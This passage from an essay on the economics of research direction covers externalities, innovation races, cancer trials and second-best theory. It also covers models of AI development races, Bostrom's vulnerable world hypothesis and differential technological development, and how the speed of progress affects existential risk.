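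Many harms also have no price. An *externality* is a harm or benefit to people other than those making the decision. Acemoglu gives the example of Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch, whose chemistry led to synthetic fertiliser, which greatly raised crop yields, and to the large-scale production of explosives that killed millions. An explosives maker pays for ammonia and labour, but not for most of the deaths the explosives cause.

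People who aren't born yet can't pay for anything. Investors can partly act for them by buying things that later generations will want to buy. But patents expire after about twenty years, and investors discount distant returns. At 5% a year, a benefit worth a billion dollars in two hundred years is worth about $58,000 today.

Living people with little money face a milder version of the same problem. Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry found that plant breeders mostly develop crops that resist the pests of rich countries, and estimated that better-targeted research could raise world farm output by about 58%. Acemoglu and colleagues found that medical research responded to the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones. Innovators are also drawn to what they know. *Social Push and the Direction of Innovation* (Einiö, Feng and Jaravel, 2019) found, using American and Finnish data,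 that they tend to create products bought by people of their own sex, age and social class.

### Too little research and the wrong research

Spillovers are mainly a reason to expect too little research overall. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated in 2013 that corporate research returns at least twice as much to society as to the companies that do it. A general subsidy could correct this shortfall, but if it doubled every research program, it would also double the harmful ones, and it would not move effort from fields where it is worth little to fields where it is worth a lot.

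Acemoglu built a model to study this question of direction separately. A fixed number of scientists choose between improving technology 1 and technology 2, and each goes where the profit is higher. Let n be the ratio of technology 2 to technology 1 that results, and n* the ratio that would be best for society. Then

n*/n = [(μ₁/μ₂) × (1 + μ₂)/(1 + μ₁) × (1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁)]^(σ/(1 − δσ)).

Here μ is a technology's markup (how far its price exceeds its production cost, as a fraction of that cost) and τ is the harm it does to outsiders. The elasticity σ measures how easily the inputs to one technology can replace those of the other, and δ measures how much past progress in a field makes further progress in it easier. The formula holds when δσ is below 1. If the two technologies have equal markups and do equal harm, the bracket equals 1 and the market directs research correctly. A higher markup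 on technology 2, or more harm from it, makes n* smaller than n, so too many scientists work on technology 2.

The exponent can turn a small bias into a large one. In one of his estimates for car engines, the bracket is 0.87, but the exponent is between 5 and 6 because fields build strongly on their own past work, so the best ratio of fossil-fuel to clean technology is less than half the actual one.

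| Choice of direction | Source of bias | n*/n | Estimated welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation rather than tools that help workers | Harm to workers who lose good jobs | 0.79–0.82 | About 1% |
| Curing disease rather than preventing it | Higher markups on cures | 0.43–0.45 | 5–6% of health care consumption |
| Fossil-fuel rather than clean cars | Climate damage in the United States | 0.44–0.57 | 2–3% |
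| Fossil-fuel rather than clean cars | Climate damage worldwide | Near 0 | – |

Acemoglu calls these results suggestive and urges ample caution, since both the harms and the markups are uncertain. For health, he also tried measuring the healthy years of life that each dollar buys. This gave a ratio of about 0.6, which is closer to the ideal, but a much larger loss of 17–18%.

The table offers only limited reassurance about the long-run future because it measures losses in present consumption, though a world that lost only a few percent of its value to misdirected research could still be a near-best future. The two rows for cars also show that the results depend heavily on whose losses count. Society should do about half as much fossil-fuel innovation relative to clean innovation if only damage in the United States counts, and almost none if damage everywhere counts. Even the worldwide estimate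 discounts harm to future people at 2% a year.

The estimates also cover only externalities and markups. Acemoglu names other causes that he could not measure, including inequality, failures to coordinate on a better technology, and fashions among researchers. He suspects that artificial intelligence researchers follow a fashion for matching human performance instead of helping people work. In *Diversity and Technological Progress*, he argues that markets also neglect alternative technologies that will be useful only later, because newer inventions may replace them before their inventors have earned much. Firms may also miss good projects by accident. In the model in *Coordination frictions and economic growth*, firms can't coordinate, so several pursue the same idea while nobody pursues other profitable ones.

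Defenders of markets answer that governments would choose worse, and they have plenty of examples. Acemoglu accepts this objection. He thinks markets are best at experimenting, so he wants governments to correct only biases they can measure, such as a harm with no price, and not to guess which inventions will succeed. This limit is sensible, but it leaves the correction weakest where nobody can measure the harm in advance.

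### Racing to the easier discovery

Even companies that captured the full value of their inventions and harmed nobody could choose the wrong projects. Bryan and Lemus (2017) give two reasons in *The direction of innovation*: firms race towards easy but less valuable discoveries, and they take on difficult projects from which they can keep a larger share of the value.

A later paper, *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022), isolates the effect of racing. In its example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug is worth 6 if nothing else is available. Once one exists, the other is worth half as much, because a partly vaccinated population needs less treatment and a population with a good drug needs less vaccination. Inventing the vaccine first yields 10 + 3 = 13, and inventing the drug first yields 6 + 5 = 11. Each firm receives the full value of whatever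 it invents.

Suppose also that the drug takes half as long to find as the vaccine and that delay does no harm. After the first discovery, all the firms turn to the other project and have equal chances of finishing it. The table compares a firm's expected reward if every firm starts on the vaccine with its expected reward if it alone starts on the drug.

| Firms in the field | Stays on the vaccine with the others | Switches to the drug alone |
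|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.50 | 6.17 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 3.35 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.43 |

A single firm would pursue the vaccine first, since it will make both discoveries and wants the better order. With four or more firms, each does better by working on the drug whatever the others do, so they all do, and society gets 11 instead of 13. A firm that wins with the drug collects its 6 at once, while its competitors bear most of the fall in the vaccine's value. This incentive grows with the number of firms, and higher rewards attract more firms, so research in a field can become more likely to go in the wrong direction as the field becomes more profitable.

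Bryan and colleagues tried to measure this using data on firms that began work on Covid-19 in the first half of 2020. They estimate that in the best allocation 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines and 17% more on novel compounds. Only 10.2% of the vaccine gap would remain if firms earned the full social value of their inventions. So racing did some harm, but most of the shortfall arose because firms couldn't capture enough of a vaccine's value.

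The remedy is hard to design. Bryan and Lemus show that a policy can correct the direction of research only if it accounts for inventions that firms could have made but didn't. Ordinary patents and prizes reward inventions that exist. Bryan and Lemus add, in an abstract reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), that such policies may even leave society worse off than no policy. Hayek's objection to planners applies here too, because nobody has good information about inventions that don't exist.

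### Cancer trials

Cancer research offers a test of whether companies neglect slow projects. A company usually files for a patent before it starts clinical trials, and the patent lasts twenty years from filing. To prove that a drug extends life, researchers often have to wait until enough patients have died. Each year of waiting leaves the company one year less of protected sales, so if the wait is fifteen years, it has at most five years of them. Trials for late-stage cancers are shorter than those for early-stage cancers or prevention because the patients die sooner.

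In *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) compared the number of trials for different types and stages of cancer with how long patients usually survived. Companies ran fewer trials for patients who could expect to live longer. Budish and colleagues traced this bias to two possible causes, the fixed patent term and companies' impatience for profits.

Two comparisons count against the innocent explanations for the bias toward late-stage patients, that they need new drugs most or that early-stage research is harder. Regulators often accept measures such as blood counts in place of survival for blood cancers, which makes trials shorter, and longer-lived patients with these cancers attracted more research than similar patients with other cancers. The bias was also stronger in privately financed trials than in publicly financed ones, although the biology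 was the same for both.

Budish and colleagues estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. The figure is rough, since it depends on how much trials that nobody ran would have extended patients' lives. The evidence that the bias exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. That evidence concerns delays of ten or fifteen years, and a company that avoids those has even less reason to favour work whose benefits are two centuries away. Public funders can fill some of the gap, as they did for cancer, if they notice it.

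### Why a local improvement can make things worse

Research as a whole may not steadily improve even if each program fixes whatever it can. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in their 1956 work on the *theory of second best* that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for an optimum, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable. For instance, a monopoly that pollutes a river sells less than would be best for its customers, but it also pollutes less than a competitive industry would. Breaking it up would lower the price, but the added pollution could kill the fish.

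Bryan and colleagues give the example of a patent buyout, in which a government buys an inventor's patent and lets anyone use it. This ends the monopoly price, but the payment makes invention more profitable, so more firms enter the field and the race towards quick, less valuable projects gets worse.

The same thing can happen to the long-run future. Suppose humanity has a 95% chance of surviving, and the future is worth 10 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected value is 9.5. A research program finds a cheap way to make almost any chemical, which raises the value of survival to 12. It also lets small groups make terrible poisons, which lowers the chance of survival to 75%. The expected value falls to 0.75 × 12 = 9.0. In MacAskill and Assadi's terms, the program adds 1.5 by improving the quality of the future and subtracts 2.0 by lowering the chance of survival.

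The program succeeded by its own standards, and its customers would agree. Its effect on expected value depends on other programs. If one of them had developed protection against the poisons, so that the chance of survival stayed at 95%, the expected value would have risen to 11.4. The program leaves the expected value unchanged if the chance of survival is about 79%, but chemists who measure success by yield and cost have no reason to calculate this threshold.

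Lipsey and Lancaster showed that local improvements aren't guaranteed to make things better overall, but not that they usually backfire. Most probably don't, and better batteries or anaesthetics seem good in almost any world. Planners lack the same guarantee, since they too can correct one fault and worsen another.

### Racing at the expense of safety

The chemists in that example lowered humanity's chance of survival by accident. Competitors can also do so knowingly, because safety work takes time and only the winner gets the prize. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a race to build advanced AI, but the mathematics would apply to any dangerous technology with a large enough prize for being first.

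Each of n teams has a skill level that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the *enmity* between teams. If e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

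Suppose all teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The rival would then get almost s − Δ instead of (1 − e)s, which is better for it if es > Δ. So the leader can't choose more than Δ/e without giving the rival a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity lets it choose 0.6, which cuts the chance to 40%.

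Teams that know nobody's skill, including their own, choose μ/(en). A team that knows only its own skill, c, chooses c/(e(n − 1) + 1). No team can choose more than 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 4.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's skill is known | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone's skill is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |
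| 10 | 0.5 | 20.0% | 33.9% | 44.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 20.0% | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 1 | 60.0% | 63.6% | 65.2% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, because each has a smaller chance of winning or a smaller lead to protect. In the table's one exception, where enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own skill, going from two teams to five slightly lowers the risk. The best of five teams is likely to be more skilled than the better of two, so it can give up less safety. Surprisingly, the risk is higher when teams know where they stand, because teams that know they are nearly level cut safety sharply, while a team that doesn't know hesitates to give it up.

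Cutting corners on safety to win the race hurts the racers too. With five teams, full enmity and full knowledge, each team has a one-in-five chance of winning, and the winner has about a 55% chance of being safe, so each team has about an 11% chance of winning safely. If all five could bind themselves to full safety, that chance would rise to 20%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) starts from this race to the bottom and studies whether firms would agree beforehand to give away much of any enormous profit, which would make winning less important.

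In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each team chooses once how cautious to be, and a disaster ruins everyone. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, in which safe developers spend more and move more slowly, and the risk falls on those who skip precautions. Individual and collective interests then conflict only under some combinations of risk and timing, so rules that always demand more caution can do harm.

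Secrecy also looks less helpful when firms can respond to one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. The firms race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high. Hiding their capabilities makes it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can check on the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research. Polanyi's mutual adjustment would then break down for safety results, which everyone needs.

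Experiments give the models some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and their choices depended on what their opponent had just done. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A laboratory game can't reproduce the stakes of a real race, but this one suggests that people who would accept a slower pace while ahead may abandon it if they fall behind.

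Competitors must also think that winning is worth the danger before they will race, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that it is. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do. Supporters of racing often describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* replies that these supporters overestimate the prize and underestimate the risks, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If this is right, restraint would be in each competitor's own interest. That would help the optimist only if competitors recognised it, since a mistaken belief about the prize is enough to start a race.

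## Whether the order of discovery matters

The optimist's third premise is that the order in which discoveries arrive matters little to where humanity ends up. A race can decide who makes a discovery and when, but if a slower competitor would have made it a few years later, the optimist can say that the race changed little. If the premise is true, badly aimed rewards only make people wait longer for vaccines or clean engines, and a delay of a few decades is small compared with a future of millions of years.

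### If somebody will invent everything anyway

The best support for the premise is Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture*. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain all "important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" (quoted in the online introduction *Differential technological development*).

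The conjecture includes no date, and it is about capabilities rather than particular machines. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg points out that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple ones that nobody will ever build. He thinks this hardly matters if an advanced civilisation could build whatever it needed. He also gives examples of ideas that took a long time to be built, such as the programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991.

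Examples like this are weaker evidence than they look, because we remember the old ideas that somebody eventually carried out. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that confident predictions that AI will transform society depend on contestable views of history as well as on technical knowledge. They add that such predictions create pressure to build such AI first, so believing that someone will build a technology anyway can help bring it about.

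Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't establish the optimist's premise, which also requires that two histories with the same final technologies end equally well. The conjecture doesn't guarantee this, because a civilisation has to survive until the end, and the same technologies can be in different hands when it gets there. Bostrom himself rejects the inference, writing that it also matters when people develop a technology, "by whom, and in what context".

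He was answering scientists who say that cutting funds for a dangerous field is futile because someone else will do the work. He notices that hardly anyone objects this way when a government offers to increase funding, although by the same reasoning that would be equally futile. One explanation is self-interest. Another is that a technology may bring a small benefit to the country that develops it and a larger harm to everyone. A country that expects the harm whatever it does has a reason to take the benefit.

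### Surviving the interval

Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 10 and its remedy in year 30, with a 1% chance of ruin in each year between. The chance of surviving those twenty years is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If researchers find the remedy ten years sooner, the chance rises to 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. Every civilisation that lasts to year 30 has both technologies, as the completion conjecture predicts, but on the original schedule 18% of civilisations are ruined before then.

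Doubling the speed of all research moves the danger from year 10 to year 5 and the remedy from year 30 to year 15. This cuts the interval between them from twenty years to ten, as finding the remedy ten years sooner would. But the shorter interval lowers the risk only if the risk builds up over time. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses Bostrom's distinction between *state risks*, which accumulate for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition, and *step risks*, which come with a single event. Living with nuclear arsenals is a state risk. An experiment that might set off an uncontrollable reaction is a step risk, and running it sooner would not reduce that risk.

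The table compares the two kinds of risk. The last column assumes that the technology brings an 18% chance of ruin when it arrives and no danger afterwards, which makes the total risk the same in both columns if nothing changes. The table also assumes that the remedy works perfectly.

| What changes | Danger arrives | Remedy arrives | Survival if the risk is 1% a year | Survival if the risk is 18% on arrival |
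|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 30 | 82% | 82% |
| The remedy comes ten years sooner | Year 10 | Year 20 | 90% | 82% |
| The danger comes ten years later | Year 20 | Year 30 | 90% | 82% |
| All research goes twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 15 | 90% | 82% |
| Only the dangerous field goes twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 30 | 78% | 82% |
| The remedy comes first | Year 10 | Year 5 | 100% | 100% |
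| All research stops in year 20 | Year 10 | Never | Falls towards 0% | 82% |

If the risk comes all at once, a remedy helps only if it is ready beforehand, so shortening the interval makes no difference. If the risk recurs every year, stopping research halfway is the worst option in the table, because the danger continues and no remedy is ever found.

Sandberg suggests two ways history might have gone better. He sees no strong reason why long sea voyages had to come before vaccines or antibiotics, and he thinks the New World would have escaped massive pandemics if the order had been reversed. This is fairly believable, since Chinese records describe inoculation against smallpox in 1549. He also imagines rockets arriving before nuclear weapons, so that settlements beyond Earth could have survived a nuclear war. That is harder to believe, since more than sixty years of human spaceflight have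 not produced a settlement that could survive alone.

The optimist can reply that 1% a year is an overestimate. At 0.01% a year, the twenty-year interval would lower the chance of survival by only 0.2%, and the order of those two inventions would matter little. So the premise may well be true of most discoveries but badly wrong about a few.

### When early choices stick

Order can also matter when nobody is in danger. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model of two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them. People choose one after another, in random order. Half are better suited to technology A and half to technology B. For example, each person might get a benefit of 10 from the technology that suits them or 7 from the other, plus 1 for every earlier adopter of the one they choose.

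At first everyone takes whichever technology suits them, A or B. But once A is four adopters ahead, even people suited to B do better with A, so A's lead can only grow. The same happens if B gets four ahead. One of them is certain to get that far ahead eventually, after sixteen adopters on average, and A and B are equally likely to do it.

The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose A gives each adopter a benefit of 10, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, while B gives 4, plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. After a hundred adoptions, A gives the next adopter 20, but B would have given 34 if the same hundred people had chosen it.

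Robin Cowan applied this reasoning to nuclear power in 1990. In the early 1950s engineers were considering reactors cooled by ordinary water, heavy water, gas or liquid metal. The US Navy chose ordinary water because it wanted a compact reactor for submarines. The design suited that purpose well, but the Navy's engineers weren't looking for the best way to supply cities with electricity. American manufacturers gained experience from the Navy's program, adapted the design for power stations and sold it abroad, and most of the world's power reactors now use it. Cowan argued that the design succeeded because of this head start, not because it was clearly superior.

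Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, doubt that markets often get stuck with a much worse technology. They argue that if B were far better, its owner could profit by paying early users to adopt it. This argument is good when users would pay for the improvement, but weaker when the better design mainly protects outsiders, for example by making accidents rarer, because the owner can't charge those outsiders for the benefit.

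Sandberg describes the completion conjecture as in a sense a denial of path dependence. On this view, early choices shape technology for a while, but in the long run people can do everything that is possible. The reactor example fits this, since people can still build gas-cooled reactors. But even if the conjecture is true, a society may spend many decades with the wrong design. The conjecture also doesn't address whether values and institutions formed in those decades could later change.

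### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls without finding a black one, and cannot put a ball back.

Bostrom thinks we have been lucky so far. Nuclear weapons need rare materials that only large and expensive facilities can refine. As Sandberg says, there was no reason in advance why household ingredients couldn't have set off a nuclear chain reaction. If they could have, civilisation might well have ended once the method became widely known.

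Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left its *semi-anarchic default condition*. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. And people's motives differ so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

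Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How the devastation happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people who want it can cause it | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials |
| 2a | Powerful states or groups can devastate the world and have an incentive to do it | Whichever state strikes first can destroy its rival's forces safely |
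| 2b | Very many people gain from slightly harmful acts, and the harm adds up | The climate is much more sensitive to emissions than ours |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and nobody intends any harm | A physics experiment starts a reaction that destroys the Earth |

His suggested solutions are to restrict technology, reduce the number of people with destructive motives, police the world closely enough to prevent attacks, or create effective global governance. To illustrate extreme policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device that records sound and video for computers to check. He does not claim that this would be desirable all things considered, or that the hypothesis is certainly true.

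One objection starts from the fact that how dangerous a technology is, represented by the colour of its ball in Bostrom's urn, depends on what has already been discovered. Bostrom accepts this, since he allows that later technologies can close a vulnerability. Suppose every danger has an antidote somewhere in the urn. If the urn holds one danger and its antidote, drawing them one at a time brings up the danger first half the time, while drawing both at once means the danger never exists without its antidote. This seems to favour free and rapid research in many fields.

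In a fuller urn, drawing more balls at once only slightly improves the odds that an antidote arrives in time. If a hundred balls come out one at a time in random order, a given antidote arrives before its danger 50% of the time. If they come out ten at a time, it arrives no later than its danger about 55% of the time. The larger benefit is that people wait less time for late antidotes. But the argument assumes that every danger has an antidote and that people can use it as soon as they discover it, whereas vaccinating a population or replacing a country's software takes years.

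A more serious objection to global surveillance, Bostrom's proposed remedy, is that it could do more harm than the dangers it is meant to prevent. Conquerors and governments caused many of the deadliest events in history, and the Mongol conquests may have killed over a tenth of the world's people. A world state would need powerful weapons and surveillance systems to keep control, and could suppress useful inventions that threatened its rule. It might also use its power badly, since existing governments often subsidise pollution they could tax. Even if the remedy would do more harm, the world could still be as vulnerable as Bostrom fears.

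### Changing the order

In 2002 Bostrom had suggested a milder response, which he called *differential technological development*. He argued that people should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, for instance, they should promote vaccines, drugs and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. In *Superintelligence* he adds that this makes sense even if the completion conjecture is true, because people can change when a technology arrives even if they cannot prevent it forever.

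In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, including Sandberg, turned the idea into a principle that funders and researchers should change the relative timing of technologies to make use of the ways they reduce one another's risks. Sandberg describes three kinds of technology that can help. *Safety technologies* modify the dangerous technology itself, as when engineers add locks to nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. *Defensive technologies* limit the damage without changing the dangerous technology, as vaccines do for engineered viruses. *Substitute technologies* provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do for coal plants.

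Cryptography is a current example. Large quantum computers could break nearly all the encryption now in use, so researchers are developing replacements before such computers exist. They can do this because they understand the threat well. In the table's terms, they are trying to make the remedy come first.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a decentralised version in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thinks its direction matters. He favours cleaner indoor air, secure software and other protections that work without a central authority deciding who deserves them. Bostrom's 2002 list included surveillance, which Buterin would rather not rely on.

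Sandberg gives a reason to hope that defensive work can succeed without agreement. Suppose twenty laboratories could each release a dangerous organism, and each has a 5% chance of mistakenly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This is the *unilateralist's curse*, and it helps explain why someone usually develops a technology that most people would rather leave alone. The same effect can also help defenders. If each of twenty funders has a 5% chance of seeing the value of a new vaccine, the chance that at least one pays for it is also 64%.

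This supports the optimist's case, since uncoordinated funders will start some protective work. But one grant rarely pays for all of a vaccine's development and delivery, whereas a single release can do all the damage. Companies also tend to put too little money into protection, as the evidence on cancer prevention and Covid-19 vaccines showed.

### Would it help to speed up everything?

Many people who want faster progress don't try to choose among technologies. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord considers a short burst that would put every kind of progress a year ahead. He concludes that its value depends on whether it would also bring humanity's end a year closer.

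Whether faster progress adds value depends on whether it also brings humanity's end forward. Suppose life has a value of 1 this year, improves by 1 each year, and ends after ten years, so the total is 55. If humanity skips ahead a year but still ends on the original date, the yearly values run from 2 to 11 and the total rises to 65. If the end also comes a year earlier, they run from 2 to 10 and the total falls to 54. Faster progress presumably wouldn't change when an asteroid arrives, but it might bring forward a catastrophe caused by technology. Ord thinks we know too little about this to rely on the usual case for progress, and he suggests either learning more or trying to speed up some kinds of progress relative to others.

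Someone could defend general progress by discounting the distant future, so that a loss at humanity's end hardly counts. In a passage reproduced in the online discussion *Responses to Toby Ord’s ‘critique’ of progress studies?*, Ord replies that this would amount to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". Christiano has a different reason for doubting that speed matters much. He expects progress to reach a limit long before history ends, so reaching it a century sooner would improve life for that century but barely change the lives of distant descendants.

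These arguments treat the chance of catastrophe as something outside the calculation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, put it at the centre. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the yearly rate of catastrophe at that level. The probability that humanity never suffers one is e^(−X), where

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

The speed of progress, dA/dt, is in the denominator, so faster progress means less time and less total risk at each level. A temporary acceleration lowers X if X is finite, and can't make matters worse if X is infinite, because catastrophe is then certain. In this model, slowing down during a dangerous period only prolongs the danger, although it feels safer to the people living through it.

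They also give a reason to expect technology to become safer eventually. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so even a fairly impatient government would spend more on safety. Risk rises while people are too poor to spend much on avoiding it, then falls once they are rich enough. In one simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving from a point when the yearly risk is 0.1%, and jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

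The result is different for risks that come with discovery itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent these by multiplying the yearly risk by (dA/dt)^ζ, where ζ measures how strongly the risk responds to speed. If ζ is 1, each discovery is equally risky at any pace, so acceleration doesn't change the total risk, as in the last column of the table. Faster progress makes each discovery safer if ζ is below 1 and more dangerous if it is above 1. Good policy widens the range of cases in which speed helps, partly because some precautions, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, cover many experiments at once. Protective equipment doesn't, since every laboratory needs its own.

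There can be a safest speed of research when existing technologies pose a risk every year and faster research makes each discovery riskier. Suppose a society makes v discoveries a year and faces a 1% yearly risk from technologies it already has, and each discovery adds a risk of 0.25% × v because people make more mistakes when they hurry. The total risk per discovery is then about (1/v + 0.25v)%, which is 1.25% at one discovery a year, 1% at two and 1.25% again at four. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and may easily be high.

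Their argument for speed assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. In their counterexample, protective policies and tools reduce risk on a fixed timetable, in proportion to (1 + t)⁻², while the danger from technology grows as (1 + t)ᵏ. If k is 0.5, total risk over time is 2, which leaves a 14% chance of survival. If faster technology raises k to 1.5, total risk is infinite and survival is impossible.

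AI seems more likely to speed up progress unevenly than evenly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI might compress a century of technical progress into ten years. Fields that depend on reasoning or simulation would advance most, while political decisions would still take time because people think slowly and institutions keep to their schedules. If a treaty to protect against a weapon still takes twenty years to negotiate, inventing the weapon sooner lengthens the time it exists without the treaty.

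The assumption about policy is doubtful too. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of a 2019 version of the paper, one commenter objects that fear of being conquered can lead countries to build dangerous technologies however rich they are. Models of racing support this, since wealth doesn't remove the advantage of being first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefits of acceleration. They also say their argument isn't a case against regulating risky technologies, and that speeding up vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may do more for safety than changing the pace of all research.

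Matt Clancy is more favourable to general progress. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), he argues that the main question is whether science could cause extinction or some other collapse of advanced civilisation. He puts the chance that faster science isn't worth this risk at about 6%, though he warns that such precision is "a bit of a fiction". He thinks it more than 90% likely that faster science is good, partly because it could end a dangerous period sooner.

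But a policy that would probably help can still have negative expected value. If faster science has a 94% chance of helping and a 6% chance of doing harm, its expected value is negative when the average harm is more than about sixteen times the average benefit. Anyone who cares mainly about the long-run future might think that extinction is far more than sixteen times as bad as slower growth. Clancy doesn't settle this comparison, and he supports measures to reduce the risks.

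### Telling a danger from a remedy

To change the order of discoveries for the better, people need to know which ones are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that they can often tell. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one can attack without fearing retaliation. A brain-computer interface might help people keep up with advanced AI, or give companies a way to control them. Geoengineering might limit climate change or disrupt the monsoon. Even vaccines can help an attacker who protects his own side first, though Nielsen thinks they are clearly defensive on balance.

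Opinions about which technologies are protective also change. In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be good to get superintelligence early, partly because it could help protect people from dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective. He also questions Bostrom's reasoning, because a superintelligence that helped attackers more than defenders would make nanotechnology more dangerous.

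Governments have made bad forecasts even about their own security. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Officials saw no military value in the work and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop stealth bombers. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, or when the technology improves gradually. For example, physicists knew before anyone built a nuclear weapon that it would release far more energy than a chemical explosive.

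Researchers may also be unable to develop a remedy until the danger exists. Car makers learned from crashes which safety features would save lives. McAleese thinks AI safety research becomes more useful as advanced AI gets closer, because researchers can then experiment on systems that resemble it. This weakens the case for simply delaying a danger, since some of the time gained may be of little use. It also supports developing a technology gradually, so that people can study weak versions before anyone builds a powerful one.

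*Differential Technological Development* (Beckstead, 2015), an early analysis for the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, shows how much can depend on one uncertain number. It used a 2008 survey of people at a conference on catastrophic risk, whose median estimate was a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, with advanced AI accounting for 5 percentage points. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over 85 years and assumed that safe advanced AI would end those other risks. Under these assumptions, getting safe advanced AI a year sooner would avoid about 0.16 percentage points of extinction risk.

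Getting advanced AI sooner also leaves less time to prepare. Beckstead supposes, as an illustration, that twenty more years of research would halve the risk from AI. Each year of preparation would then lower the risk by 0.125 points, slightly less than the 0.16 points avoided by getting AI a year sooner, so faster progress would be slightly safer. McAleese guesses that a year of preparation lowers the risk by about 1 point. With his figure in Beckstead's model, getting advanced AI a year sooner would add about 0.84 points of risk.

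Both of them stress how uncertain their numbers are, and Beckstead lists many things his model leaves out, including who develops the technology first. It is therefore hard to say whether speeding up even one well-studied technology would make humanity safer. But this uncertainty doesn't support the optimist's premise that the order of discovery hardly matters. The order matters on both estimates, and nobody has shown that researchers who ignore it tend to make discoveries in a safe order. Nielsen recommends that independent people with different backgrounds regularly reassess which technologies are protective. They would sometimes find that a program they had supported as a defence had become a threat, and they would need to be able to change course.

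## Whether mistakes are found and corrected in time

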